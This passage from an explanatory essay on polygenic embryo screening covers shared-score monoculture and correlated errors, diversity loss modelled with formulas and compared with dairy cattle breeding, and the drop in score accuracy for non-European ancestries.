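Bommasani and colleagues suspected that models that only share components would also fail the same people. On three fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, generally more for individuals than for racial groups. When the models were adapted from one large general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended on the adaptation method. By analogy, two providers that train on the same cohort should tend to fail the same families, but their methods could weaken this tendency.

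*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effect in real decisions. It covered 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used software from one company, pymetrics, to score people on how they play online games. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four jobs would be rejected from all of them, as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Most of these applicants were scored by different models that used the same stored game results, and very few by the same model at two employers. Rival providers can similarly build different scores from the same GWAS.

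For comparison, the team analysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms that did not rely on a single vendor. The share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to matched the rate expected by chance. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the researchers made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one is likely to get many rejections even from firms that don't share a vendor.

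Rejection everywhere is also a smaller problem in IVF, because only one couple might choose a given embryo. The nearest equivalent occurs when a couple pays another provider for a second opinion. If both scores use the same mistaken weights, the second report will tend to repeat the first one's mistake and make the couple more confident in it.

### Mistakes that surface decades later

Unlike clinics, employers have a way to escape a bad shared algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that a firm can gain an advantage by finding good candidates whom its competitors' algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture seems to pose no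 grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models.

But competition can only correct mistakes that someone notices. An employer often knows within months whether a new employee is any good, whereas a couple who select against Alzheimer's disease may wait 70 years to learn whether their child develops it. They will never learn what would have happened to the embryos they did not transfer. A provider whose Alzheimer's score is worthless therefore does not lose customers over it.

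The delay also increases the number of families affected. If the 150 clinics in the earlier example together rank embryos for 15,000 couples a year, a fault will affect 150,000 couples if it takes ten years to emerge and 600,000 if it takes 40. A fault would emerge much sooner in scores for diseases that begin in childhood, as type 1 diabetes often does, than in scores for diseases of old age.

### How far scores for one disease agree

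How much this matters in practice depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors of real scores. Researchers cannot measure ρ directly because they do not know anyone's true genetic risk, but they can measure how far different scores agree about the same people.

Bellou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Alzheimer's disease prediction*, used three methods and the results of two GWAS to calculate scores for 568 people in one cohort and 766 in another, about 30% of whom had the disease. One GWAS compared about 22,000 diagnosed patients with 42,000 healthy people. The other was much larger, but more than half of its cases were "proxy" cases, people counted as cases because of dementia in their family.

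The correlation between scores was above 0.90 when the team kept the same GWAS and method and changed only the reference data on linkage disequilibrium. It was as low as 0.22 in one cohort and 0.30 in the other when the scores came from different GWAS. Of the people in the highest or lowest fifth by one score, between 26% and 65% stayed in the same fifth when the team switched to the other GWAS. The average was 39%, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

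However, the choice of GWAS and method hardly affected accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy, the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, varied by at most 0.06 for any one way of modelling the risk. A provider could therefore switch to the other GWAS and report almost the same accuracy, but give many families a different ranking.

Versions of the score agreed more closely when the team counted a person's *APOE* alleles separately, because this gene has a large effect on Alzheimer's risk and every version then treated it the same way. Most diseases have no common variant of comparable effect that would make their scores agree more.

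The largest comparison is of scores for coronary artery disease. In *Population Performance and Individual Agreement of Coronary Artery Disease Polygenic Risk Scores* (2024), Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues calculated 50 scores, most from the PGS Catalog, for 171,095 Americans. They found 48 practically equal in accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the 48 was only 0.35, and agreement between the two best scores was 0.65. The most accurate score depended on the biobank and the measure of accuracy, so a clinic could not resolve the disagreement by choosing the top score.

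In the study, 84% of people were in the highest fifth by at least one score and in the lowest fifth by another. With 48 scores, almost everyone would be in both groups if the scores were unrelated. In the version published in *JAMA*, 20% of people were in the highest 5% by at least one score and in the lowest 5% by another, according to Penn Medicine's *Study highlights inconsistencies of genetic markers for predicting heart disease* (2024). Unrelated scores would put more than 80% of people in both groups. The coronary scores clearly have a good deal in common, but not enough for one to replace another.

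Scores for other diseases can also be similarly accurate but use partly different variants. *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister et al., 2022) compared an older and a newer score for each of breast cancer, hypertension and dementia. The two scores for each disease had almost identical accuracy, yet at least 20% of the variants in the older score had no close substitute in the newer one.

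### What agreement can and cannot prove

If two scores for the same disease rank two embryos in opposite orders, at least one score is wrong about which embryo has the lower genetic risk, unless the scores predict slightly different things, as those from the two Alzheimer's GWAS may. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both scores may be close to the truth or both may contain the same mistakes. Abramowitz and colleagues found the highest correlations between scores from the same study, and warn that a common dataset "can inflate agreement".

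A simple model separates the two explanations. Let a be the share of the true genetic risk that each score captures, and let ρ again be the correlation between their errors. The correlation between two equally accurate scores is then

c = a + (1 − a)ρ

Suppose that a perfect score would explain 30% of the variance in liability and that real scores explain 10%. Then a is one third, and two scores with independent errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Any correlation above that comes from shared errors. The table applies this to three levels of agreement. It also gives the chance that two scores put a pair of embryos in the same order, which is ½ + arcsin(c)/π if the scores agree as well among siblings as among strangers.

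| Correlation between scores (c) | Same order for two embryos | Correlation between errors (ρ) | Average error over 150 clinics, each with its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 61% | 0.03 | 0.18σ |
| 0.65 | 73% | 0.48 | 0.69σ |
| 0.90 | 86% | 0.85 | 0.92σ |

Scores with a correlation of 0.35 often disagree about which embryo a couple should transfer, but their errors largely cancel across the country. The consistency of scores with a correlation of 0.90 looks reassuring, but they have almost the same errors. At 0.22, the lowest correlation in the Alzheimer's study, two scores would put a pair of embryos in the same order only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

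High agreement becomes less worrying as scores improve. If they captured 80% of the true genetic risk, a correlation of 0.90 between two scores would imply a correlation of only 0.5 between their errors, and the errors would be much smaller.

Shared errors are easier to measure in language models, the systems behind chatbots, because researchers know the right answers to the test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than expected by chance. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

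Polygenic scores might show the same pattern. In the coronary study, the more accurate scores also tended to agree more with one another. Some of that agreement must come from the scores getting closer to the truth, but the language model results show that greater accuracy does not guarantee more independent errors.

Improving one model also does not necessarily help the people whom other models fail. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech. The study found that when one company's system improved, the gains went mainly to people whom its competitors' systems already classified correctly.

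### When one shared score is better

Independent errors are of little use if the scores are inaccurate. Suppose the 150 clinics could either share a well-tested score with an r² of 0.10 or each build their own with an r² of 0.05. For a disease with a 10% risk, the shared score would prevent about 615 cases among 15,000 children, and the separate scores about 450. The separate scores would prevent more cases on average only if the shared score had at least a 27% chance of being completely worthless. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcome might still prefer the separate scores, but would be accepting about 165 more cases of disease in exchange for a more predictable total.

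Careful testing is also expensive, which is a reason to do it once for many users. Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues (2024) prepared a common set of scores for clinical use in diverse US populations, described in *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores*.

Clinics could also share a score that combines many others. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's ability. Firms that averaged all their estimates into one shared ranking made the best hires, followed closely by firms with separate rankings. Firms that shared a single estimate did worst. Unlike a set of competing providers, a combined score would improve each couple's own choice.

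The gain from averaging depends on where the component scores come from. By the averaging formula, combining ten scores with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of the error from σ to 0.32σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 0.91σ. Hedden and Raghavan argue, against critics of monoculture, that separate algorithms are unlikely to make independent errors when their training data overlap. In practice, the alternative to one shared score may be several scores with mostly the same faults.

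Sharing a score also makes some faults easier to find. If a clinic's score is worthless, about ten of its 100 children will develop the disease when the provider predicted about six, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 150 clinics using the same score, about 1,500 of 15,000 children would develop it when the provider predicted 885, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. If each clinic used a different score, each score could be tested on only 100 children. Researchers can pool the records only if the clinics used the same version of the score and someone kept track of the children.

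Hedden and Raghavan consider the lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, because a shared algorithm may keep passing over candidates it has underrated, and the mistake may never be discovered. If every couple transfers the embryo that one score ranks first, few children will come from the embryos it ranks last, so records from that score alone cannot show whether it ranked them correctly. If clinics used two scores, some couples would transfer embryos that the other score ranks low, and the health of their children would help to show whether that low rank was right.

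## Effects on genetic diversity: calculations and evidence from dairy cattle

Couples who rank their embryos with the same score all select against the same alleles. Critics worry that if enough couples do this, the population will lose variants that later generations might need. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report from the conservative US think tank the Heritage Foundation, states that embryo screening "narrows genetic diversity". *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) reviews 54 articles and reports similar worries about the effects on whole populations.

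Capalbo and colleagues class the loss of diversity as a minor possible harm. They argue that even if every couple used the screening, one generation would change the average score by at most about one standard deviation. For a disease with 400 risk alleles, they estimate this change at roughly √400, or 20 alleles, which is 5% of the total. A substantial loss of diversity would therefore take many generations. They added in 2024 that "more formal estimates are not yet available", and none appears to have been published since. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues also judged the worry "mostly unfounded", but they modelled editing embryos' DNA, which is not yet possible on the scale they consider. For embryo selection, standard population genetics is enough for a first estimate.

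### How far one generation moves an allele

Suppose every couple transfers the best of n embryos. A risk allele has frequency p and weight a in the score, which has standard deviation σ in the population.

Choosing the best embryo lowers the score by an average of i(n) × σ/√2, which is the earlier gain formula in units of the score. To find how much one allele contributes, start with the variance of the score among sibling embryos, σ²/2, and the covariance between the score and the number of copies of the allele, a × p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 2a × p(1 − p)/σ², the average difference in copies for each unit of difference in score. Multiplying this by the fall in the score gives the number of copies that the average child loses. Each child has two copies of every variant, so the frequency of the risk allele falls by half that number:

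Δp = p(1 − p) × a × i(n) / (√2 × σ)

The formula applies to variants of small effect that embryos inherit independently. It also assumes every chosen embryo leads to a birth. Failed transfers weaken selection, as Klausner and colleagues showed for disease risk, so the formula gives an upper bound.

For a score with 400 variants of equal weight, each with a frequency of 50%, the standard deviation is a × √(400 × 0.5), or 14.1a. With five embryos, i(n) is 1.16 and Δp is 0.0145, so the frequency of each risk allele falls from 50% to about 48.5%. The average child carries 388 risk alleles instead of 400, or 2.9% fewer. Couples would need about eight embryos each to lower the average score by a full standard deviation.

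Geneticists often measure diversity by heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a variant drawn at random from the population differ. It equals 2p(1 − p), and here it falls from 0.5 to 0.4996, a drop of less than 0.1%.

When only some couples screen their embryos, the change shrinks in proportion.

| Couples who screen | Fall in each risk allele's frequency (percentage points) | Fall in the population's average score (standard deviations) |
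|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |
| 3% | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Allele frequencies also drift by chance, because parents pass on a random half of their DNA. In a population with a million parents per generation, drift typically moves a frequency of 50% by about 0.035 percentage points. Screening by 3% of couples would change frequencies by about the same amount, and screening by 0.1% would change them by less than a twentieth as much. But drift is as likely to reverse as to continue, whereas selection with an unchanged score lowers the frequency of the same alleles in every generation.

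The tiny loss of heterozygosity depends partly on the starting frequency. Heterozygosity is highest when an allele's frequency is 50%, so a small move away hardly reduces it. If the 400 risk alleles all start at 20%, each falls to 18.8% and heterozygosity drops by 4.4%. If they start at 80%, each falls to 78.8% and heterozygosity rises by 4.3%, because the rarer protective alleles become more common. A score with equal numbers of both kinds causes a net loss of less than 0.1%, as before. A score whose risk alleles were mostly the rarer ones would reduce diversity more.

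The more variants a score includes, the less selection on it changes the frequency of each. Visscher and colleagues mention a height score based on about 12,000 positions in the genome. If these had equal weights and frequencies of 50%, and all parents chose the highest-scoring of five embryos, each frequency would change by only 0.27 percentage points. According to *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (2017), recent natural selection can likewise greatly change the average of a trait such as height while having a negligible effect on any single allele's frequency.

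### Why the chosen children have more similar scores

Although allele frequencies hardly change, scores vary less among children from selected embryos than among other children. Selection affects only the variance among a couple's embryos, which is half of the total. The best of five random draws has 45% of the variance of a single draw, so choosing the best of five embryos shrinks this half from 0.50 to 0.22 of the normal total. With the unchanged half added, the variance among children from selected embryos is about 72% of normal.

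Most of this variance would return if couples stopped selecting. An embryo can rank first despite carrying a risk allele if it has protective alleles elsewhere, so risk alleles tend to occur alongside protective ones in the chosen children. These combinations make the children's totals more alike, even though almost all the alleles remain in the population. When the children become parents, their chromosomes assort at random and exchange segments, which breaks up the combinations. For variants on different chromosomes, half of the missing variance returns in each generation. The variance would rise to 86% of normal in the next generation and 93% in the one after. Variants close together on a chromosome would take longer to separate.

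If every generation selected in the same way, the variance would keep falling, to 59% in the second generation and eventually towards 45%. People would still differ almost as much in their risk of disease, because the score explains little of the variation in risk. With an r² of 0.10, a 28% fall in the score's variance reduces the variance in liability by less than 3%.

If only a minority of couples screen, the population's scores become more varied. The screened children have a lower average score than everyone else, and this gap adds more variance than their similarity to one another removes. Total variance rises by about 1% at 3% uptake and stays above normal until about 59% of couples screen. Visscher and colleagues found a comparable pattern for gene editing. Inequality in disease risk increased when a small share of people had edited genomes and decreased only when more than half did.

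### Many generations and variants of large effect

Small changes add up if couples keep selecting against the same alleles. The next table assumes that every couple chooses the highest-scoring of five embryos, that the scoring never changes, and that all the alleles start at a frequency of 50%.

| Generations | Risk allele frequency, 400 variants | Fall in heterozygosity, 400 variants | Fall in heterozygosity, 10,000 variants |
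|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 43% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 36% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 23% | 30% | 1.3% |

Selecting embryos with the same 400-variant score for 20 generations, or about 600 years, would seriously reduce diversity at those positions. But no score is likely to be used that long. Capalbo and colleagues consider a score whose r² rises from 5% to 10% over a few years. The embryo that originally ranked first of five would still rank first only 54% of the time.

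Long-term selection also need not exhaust the variation in a trait. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) cites a maize experiment in which breeders selected one line for high oil content and another for low. The two lines eventually differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection was still increasing oil content in the high line.

Variants of large effect behave very differently. If v is the share of the score's variance that a variant accounts for, the formula for the change in frequency becomes

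Δp = ½ × i(n) × √(v × p(1 − p))

Choosing the top-ranked of five embryos shifts a variant's frequency from 50% by 1.5 percentage points if the variant accounts for 1/400 of the variance, and by 9 points if it accounts for a tenth. Models of natural selection show a similar pattern. In *Response of polygenic traits under stabilising selection and mutation* (2015), a few variants of large effect can dominate a population's early response to a new environment. *Stability and response of polygenic traits to stabilizing selection and mutation* (2014) describes a simulation in which some large-effect alleles spread through the whole population, and genetic variance rose temporarily as they spread.

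*APOE* is the clearest human example. Visscher and colleagues estimate that selecting embryos against its ε4 allele would lower the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to 3.2%, so couples would have a strong reason to do it. The allele has a frequency of roughly 15% in people of European ancestry. If every couple chose whichever of five embryos had the fewest copies, the frequency would fall from 15% to 3.6% in one generation and 0.4% in two. If only 3% of couples did this, it would fall to 14.7% in the first generation.

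The HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise infections, also have large effects on the risk of some diseases, including type 1 diabetes. Different versions of these genes help it recognise different fragments of microbes, so a population may be better protected if it keeps many versions. An allele that raises the risk of diabetes might protect against a future infection. Visscher and colleagues reply that modern societies respond to epidemics such as HIV and Covid-19 with medical science rather than relying on genetic diversity. This reply depends on medicine keeping up with new infections. Visscher and colleagues also warn that some risk variants may be common because they have other roles at different times in development, and that eliminating them could have unintended effects on survival and fertility.

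### One shared score or several different ones

Using several scores would not slow the loss of *APOE* ε4 much, because any accurate Alzheimer's score selects against it. The number of scores matters more for alleles that a score weights incorrectly.

Suppose a score with 400 equally weighted variants includes one that has no effect on the disease. If every couple uses this score, the harmless allele becomes 1.5 percentage points less common and nobody benefits. If couples instead divide equally among ten scores that give the variant false weights of the same size but in independent directions, the typical net change is 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points, by the averaging formula given earlier. Near a frequency of 50%, the fall in heterozygosity depends on the square of the change, so the expected loss at this variant is a tenth as large.

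Providers that train on the same cohorts get less of this protection. If the ten false weights have a correlation of 0.5, the typical change is still 1.1 points.

Each score's variance also falls less when couples use different scores. If couples choose by one score, the variance of a second score among their children falls by 28% times the square of the correlation between the two scores. At a correlation of 0.35, about the level among the coronary scores described earlier, the fall is about 3%.

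### Dairy cattle since 2009

Dairy breeding comes closest to showing what happens when almost a whole population is selected with similar scores. In genomic selection, researchers estimate weights for thousands of variants from animals with known performance, then use the weights to score young animals. Previously, breeders could not judge a bull accurately until his daughters produced milk. The first official US genomic evaluations came out in January 2009 (Cole, *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*), and the national database now holds more than ten million genotypes.

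US breeders also share an index, Lifetime Net Merit. *The role of a national evaluation system in promoting dairy sustainability* describes it as a profit function that combines the economically important traits to estimate how much lifetime profit an animal will transmit to its offspring. It resembles a health index for embryos, but is measured in dollars rather than years of life. Cole reports that the rate of genetic gain in protein yield has almost doubled for bulls of the Holstein breed, which dominates milk production.

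Inbreeding also rose. An animal's inbreeding coefficient is the chance that its two copies of a gene come from the same copy in a shared ancestor. It is 6.25% for the child of human first cousins with no other shared ancestry. Cowsmo's *CDN Inbreeding Update* (2022) gives a pedigree-based average of 8.86% for Canadian Holstein heifers born in 2021. The Bullvine, a dairy trade publication, reports 9.99% for those born in 2024. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* measured inbreeding in North American Holsteins from long stretches of DNA where an animal's two copies are identical. The average coefficient rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016.

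Geneticists convert the rate of inbreeding into an effective population size, which is the number of animals that would lose diversity equally fast if each had the same chance of becoming a parent. If inbreeding rises by ΔF per generation, the effective size is 1/(2ΔF). Makanjuola, Miglior and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of genomic selection on rate of inbreeding and coancestry*, studied 205,755 North American Holsteins born between 1990 and 2018 and found an effective size of only 43 to 66 animals. In the decade of genomic selection, inbreeding rose by 1.19 to 2.06% per generation, depending on the measure, which corresponds to an effective size of 24 to 42 by the same formula.

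A breed with these rates loses between 1.19% and 2.06% of its heterozygosity per generation, averaged across the whole genome. This is 14 to 24 times the loss calculated above for universal embryo selection with 400 variants. The loss from embryo selection mainly affects those variants and their close neighbours.

Genomic selection is not the only cause of rising inbreeding. The pedigree inbreeding of US Holstein cows rose by 0.17 percentage points a year in the early genomic period, compared with 0.16 points a year from 1985 to 2000, according to VanRaden's *Genomic Tools to Improve Progress and Preserve Variation for Future Generations*. The rise also depends on how breeders use the scores. VikingGenetics, a Nordic breeding company that sells bulls' semen and so has an interest in the comparison, reports that inbreeding increased in most cow populations after genomic selection arrived,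 including those of Italy, the US and Canada, but that the rate of increase in the three Nordic countries stayed the same from 2000 to 2020. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that genomic selection sped up genetic gain in all three French breeds studied, but that its effect on inbreeding differed between breeds.

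### A few bulls with thousands of daughters

There are millions of Holsteins, but their effective size is below 100 because breeders use very few fathers, as *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size* explains. With M fathers and F mothers, and mating otherwise random, the effective size is 4MF/(M + F). If 20 bulls fathered all the calves of a million cows, the effective size would be about 80, and adding another million cows would barely change it.

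The Bullvine reports that 20 bulls fathered about 23% of the Holsteins registered in Canada in 2025, averaging about 2,940 daughters each. Every Holstein bull now used for artificial insemination descends through the male line from one of two bulls, Chief or Elevation. Their influence began long before genomic selection. Kim, Cole and colleagues (2013) found in *Effect of Artificial Selection on Runs of Homozygosity in U.S. Holstein Cattle* that mass artificial insemination and intense selection for milk had made the breed's genomes much more alike since the 1960s.

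Chief carried one copy of a mutation in *APAF1*, a gene that embryos need to develop. Embryos with two copies of the mutation die before birth, but animals with one copy are healthy and produce plenty of milk. Breeders could not detect the mutation from milk scores, so they spread it widely without knowing. When Chief's descendants mated with one another, some embryos inherited two copies and died. Geneticists eventually traced the losses to a haplotype, a stretch of DNA that animals inherit as a block, after finding no living animals with two copies of it.

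### What selection for milk did to fertility

Breeders also reduced fertility by selecting for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) compared selected Holsteins with a line kept unselected since 1964. The selected cows took roughly 30 days longer to conceive, according to The Bullvine. The regions of the genome that selection had changed contained 198 genes involved in reproduction and 67 involved in immunity. Diversity also fell in the cattle version of the HLA region.

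Some of the genes counted here may have changed only because they lie near a variant that affects milk, since a changed region can contain many genes. Inbreeding could also explain some of the decline. But the selected and unselected lines began as the same breed, which makes the comparison much stronger than one between unrelated breeds. *Selection Signature Analysis of Whole-Genome Sequences to Identify Genome Differences* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same unselected line and confirmed that selection had altered the whole genome, not just a few major genes.

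Breeders responded by adding fertility and health to their indexes. In Hoard's Dairyman, a farming magazine, Cole said that "we don't do single-trait selection anymore" because it can quickly cause trouble. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which runs the US evaluations, now also adjusts each bull's rating for how closely the bull is related to recent heifers, as its *What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?* describes.

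A broader index doesn't remove the conflict between milk and fertility. Canada's 20 most-used bulls rank on average in the 96th percentile on the country's main index but in the 31st for fertility, and 17 of them are below the midpoint for reproduction. Cole argues that the gains from selecting on Net Merit still outweigh the losses from inbreeding, but does not know whether further inbreeding will bring a slow decline or "a sudden crash in performance".

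### What carries over to people

The rise in inbreeding seen in dairy cattle mostly doesn't carry over to embryo selection. A couple who choose among their own embryos are still the parents of the child, and every other couple can have children of their own. Birney (2019), in *Why using genetic risk scores on embryos is wrong*, points out that the large gains in animal breeding come almost exclusively from choosing which animals mate, and very rarely from choosing among embryos. Embryo selection would match the Canadian figures only if 20 men fathered almost a quarter of a country's children.

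Sperm donation is a partial exception. If clinics ranked donors by the same polygenic score and let many patients choose the top-ranked donors, a few men could father a large number of children. A harmful recessive mutation could then spread as Chief's did, though limits on the number of families per donor would contain it. Ranking embryos after the patient has chosen a donor does not add to this problem.

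Human generations are also much longer. The generation interval for North American Holstein bulls and cows has fallen to about three years, so the breed has gone through five or six generations of genomic selection since 2009. The same number of human generations would take 150 to 180 years, long enough for providers to replace their scores many times.

The lesson about fertility applies better to people, because one variant can affect several human traits too. Capalbo and colleagues give similar examples from other farm animals, such as hens whose welfare suffered because breeders selected them for egg laying. They expect less trouble from screening for human diseases, since most pairs of diseases have genetic correlations that are close to zero or positive. Choosing among a few embryos for one generation would also change an unmeasured trait far less than decades of cattle breeding did.

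However, dairy farmers record each cow's pregnancies, so they could see that their cows were taking longer to conceive and then change the index for the whole breed. A fertility provider could change its index just as easily, but a side effect on the fertility of the children it helped to select would take at least 20 years to appear.

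## Biobank evidence on ancestry, sex and score accuracy

Biobanks hold the DNA and health records of adults, so researchers can detect some errors in polygenic scores decades before any screened child falls ill. They can measure how well a score works in people unlike the volunteers whose data were used to calculate its weights. Most of those volunteers had European ancestry. People of all other ancestries make up less than 14% of participants in genome-wide association studies (GWAS), according to Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*.

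A score can be less accurate for a couple of another ancestry, which makes ranking their embryos less useful. It can also be biased in one direction, repeatedly favouring certain embryos for reasons unrelated to health. Researchers can measure the loss of accuracy well with biobank data, but the data provide much less evidence of directional bias.

### Why accuracy falls with genetic distance

Most variants in a score are only markers for an unknown causal variant nearby, and the correlation between the two, called linkage disequilibrium, differs between populations. *Reading tea leaves* (Coop, 2019) describes two neighbouring variants that both track a trait in one country, although only one affects it. In another country, a different history of recombination may have separated them, and a score that gives weight to the non-causal variant then loses its signal. If a marker's correlation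 with the causal variant is 0.9 in the study population and 0.5 among the patients, the marker captures 81% of the causal variant's contribution in the study population and 25% among the patients.

This problem is worst for people of African ancestry. Oselu, Isewon and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, trace it to the migration out of Africa, when the people who left took only part of the continent's genetic diversity with them. African populations kept more diversity, and their linkage disequilibrium extends over shorter distances, so a marker chosen in Europeans is less likely to track the causal variant in them.

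Allele frequencies also differ between ancestries. A variant contributes to the variance of a score in proportion to 2p(1 − p), where p is its frequency. This is 0.48 at a frequency of 40% but 0.095 at 5%. A variant that explains much of the risk in Europeans may therefore explain little elsewhere, while variants that matter elsewhere may be too rare in Europeans for a GWAS to detect. The Duffy-null variant, for example, strongly affects the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in people of African ancestry. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a neutrophil score on White British volunteers. The score lacked this variant because so few of the volunteers carry it.

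Environments differ too, and an allele's effect can depend on diet, smoking or medical care. Medical care can also affect the diagnoses that researchers use to test a score, since people with poor access to doctors are less likely to have their illnesses recorded.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, combined most of these causes in one model. In simplified form, it gives the accuracy among patients as a fraction of the accuracy in the study population:

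relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (h₂² / h₁²) × L

Here ρ is the correlation between the causal variants' effects in the two populations, h₁² and h₂² are the shares of the trait's variance that common variants explain in the study population and among the patients, and L is the effect of linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies. If the causal variants have the same effects and explain the same share of variance in both populations, only L remains.

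Alemu and colleagues calculated L for 54 traits and compared it with the accuracy they measured in UK Biobank. For African ancestry, L alone predicted a relative accuracy of 36%, and the measured average was 28%. Linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies therefore explain about 83% of the loss when averaged trait by trait. For East Asian ancestry, L predicted 79% but the measured figure was 31%, so these two causes explain only about a third of the loss, and for South Asian ancestry they explain a quarter.

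The cause of the remaining loss in the Asian groups is uncertain. UK Biobank has too few participants of East Asian ancestry (2,216 in this analysis) to estimate h₂² precisely. Environment probably matters for some diseases, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, whose leading cause is smoking. For that disease, linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies explain only about 10% of the loss in either Asian group. Better markers should therefore help patients of African ancestry most and may help patients of Asian ancestry less.

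### How large the gap is now

Martin and colleagues published the best-known measurements in 2019. For 17 traits in UK Biobank, scores trained on Europeans were 37% less accurate in people of South Asian ancestry than in Europeans, 50% less accurate in those of East Asian ancestry and 78% less accurate in those of African ancestry.

Ding and colleagues then showed that accuracy declines gradually with genetic distance from the training data, with no sharp boundary between groups. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 White British volunteers and applied them to 36,778 patients in ATLAS, a biobank in Los Angeles. They calculated each patient's genetic distance from the centre of the training data, and its correlation with accuracy averaged −0.95 across the traits. Among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. The closest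 tenth of Hispanic and Latino patients had about the same accuracy as the most distant tenth of patients of European ancestry.

The figure of −0.95 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team calculated each person's accuracy from a formula that depends on distance from the training data. But when they also grouped the patients by distance and compared the height score with measured height, the correlation between distance and accuracy was still −0.92. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) found a correlation of −0.96 for a European-trained score that predicts whether people take up smoking, tested in All of Us, a large and diverse US research cohort.

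The table shows how much of the gap remains in the newest results, with accuracy in each group given as a percentage of accuracy in people of European ancestry.

| Ancestry | Martin and colleagues, 17 traits (2019) | Alemu and colleagues, 47 traits (2025) | Multi-ancestry score for body mass index (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 63% | 54% | 73% |
| East Asian | 50% | 31% | 65% |
| African | 22% | 28% | 26% |
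| Latin American, mixed | not given | not given | 79% |

The columns cover different traits, so the lower East Asian figure in 2025 does not mean scores have become less accurate. The African figure is about a quarter in all three columns. The last column comes from *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index*, which combined GWAS from five ancestry groups and tested the resulting score in All of Us. The score explained 9.88% of the variance in people of European ancestry and 2.60% in those of African ancestry. The African GWAS contributed 945 associated variants and the South Asian one only 79, yet the score worked far better for South Asians. At these sample sizes, genetic closeness to Europeans seems to matter more than the number of variants found in a group's own GWAS.

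The gap also depends on the trait. In UK Biobank, Alemu and colleagues found a relative accuracy for African ancestry of 36% for blood measurements such as cholesterol, but only 12% for cognition and education. For psychiatric traits, the average was 88% in UK Biobank, with a confidence interval from below zero to 192%, and 8% in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50. These estimates differ so widely that researchers can't yet say how well psychiatric scores work for couples of African ancestry.

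Disease scores show a smaller gap on some measures. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* cites a 2024 study in which the probability that a random patient scored higher than a random healthy person was 0.77 for White Europeans, 0.74 for South Asians and 0.66 for people of African ancestry. Chance would give 0.5, so the improvement over chance for people of African ancestry was about 60% of that for White Europeans.

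"African ancestry" is a crude category. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* used data from South Africa, Uganda and the UK, and found that score accuracy differed as much among African ancestries as it did among populations from other continents. Local data can help, but so far only slightly. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* (2026) tested seven scores in one African cohort. The score trained on southern African data did best but explained only 0.11% of the variance, and even that result could be due to chance because seven scores were tested.

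### What lower accuracy costs a couple

Choosing the top-ranked embryo reduces liability by i(n) × √(r²/2), so the reduction is proportional to the square root of r². If r² falls by three quarters, from 0.10 to 0.025, the reduction halves. With five embryos, it falls from 0.26 to 0.13 standard deviations. Selection then lowers a 10% risk to 7.8%, a relative reduction of 22%. For a couple whose score has an r² of 0.10, it lowers the same risk to 5.9%, a relative reduction of 41%.

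With five embryos and a score that has lost three quarters of its r², a couple reaches 7.8%, about the same as a couple with two embryos and the more accurate score. To make up for the lost accuracy with more embryos, the first couple would need about 60 in total.

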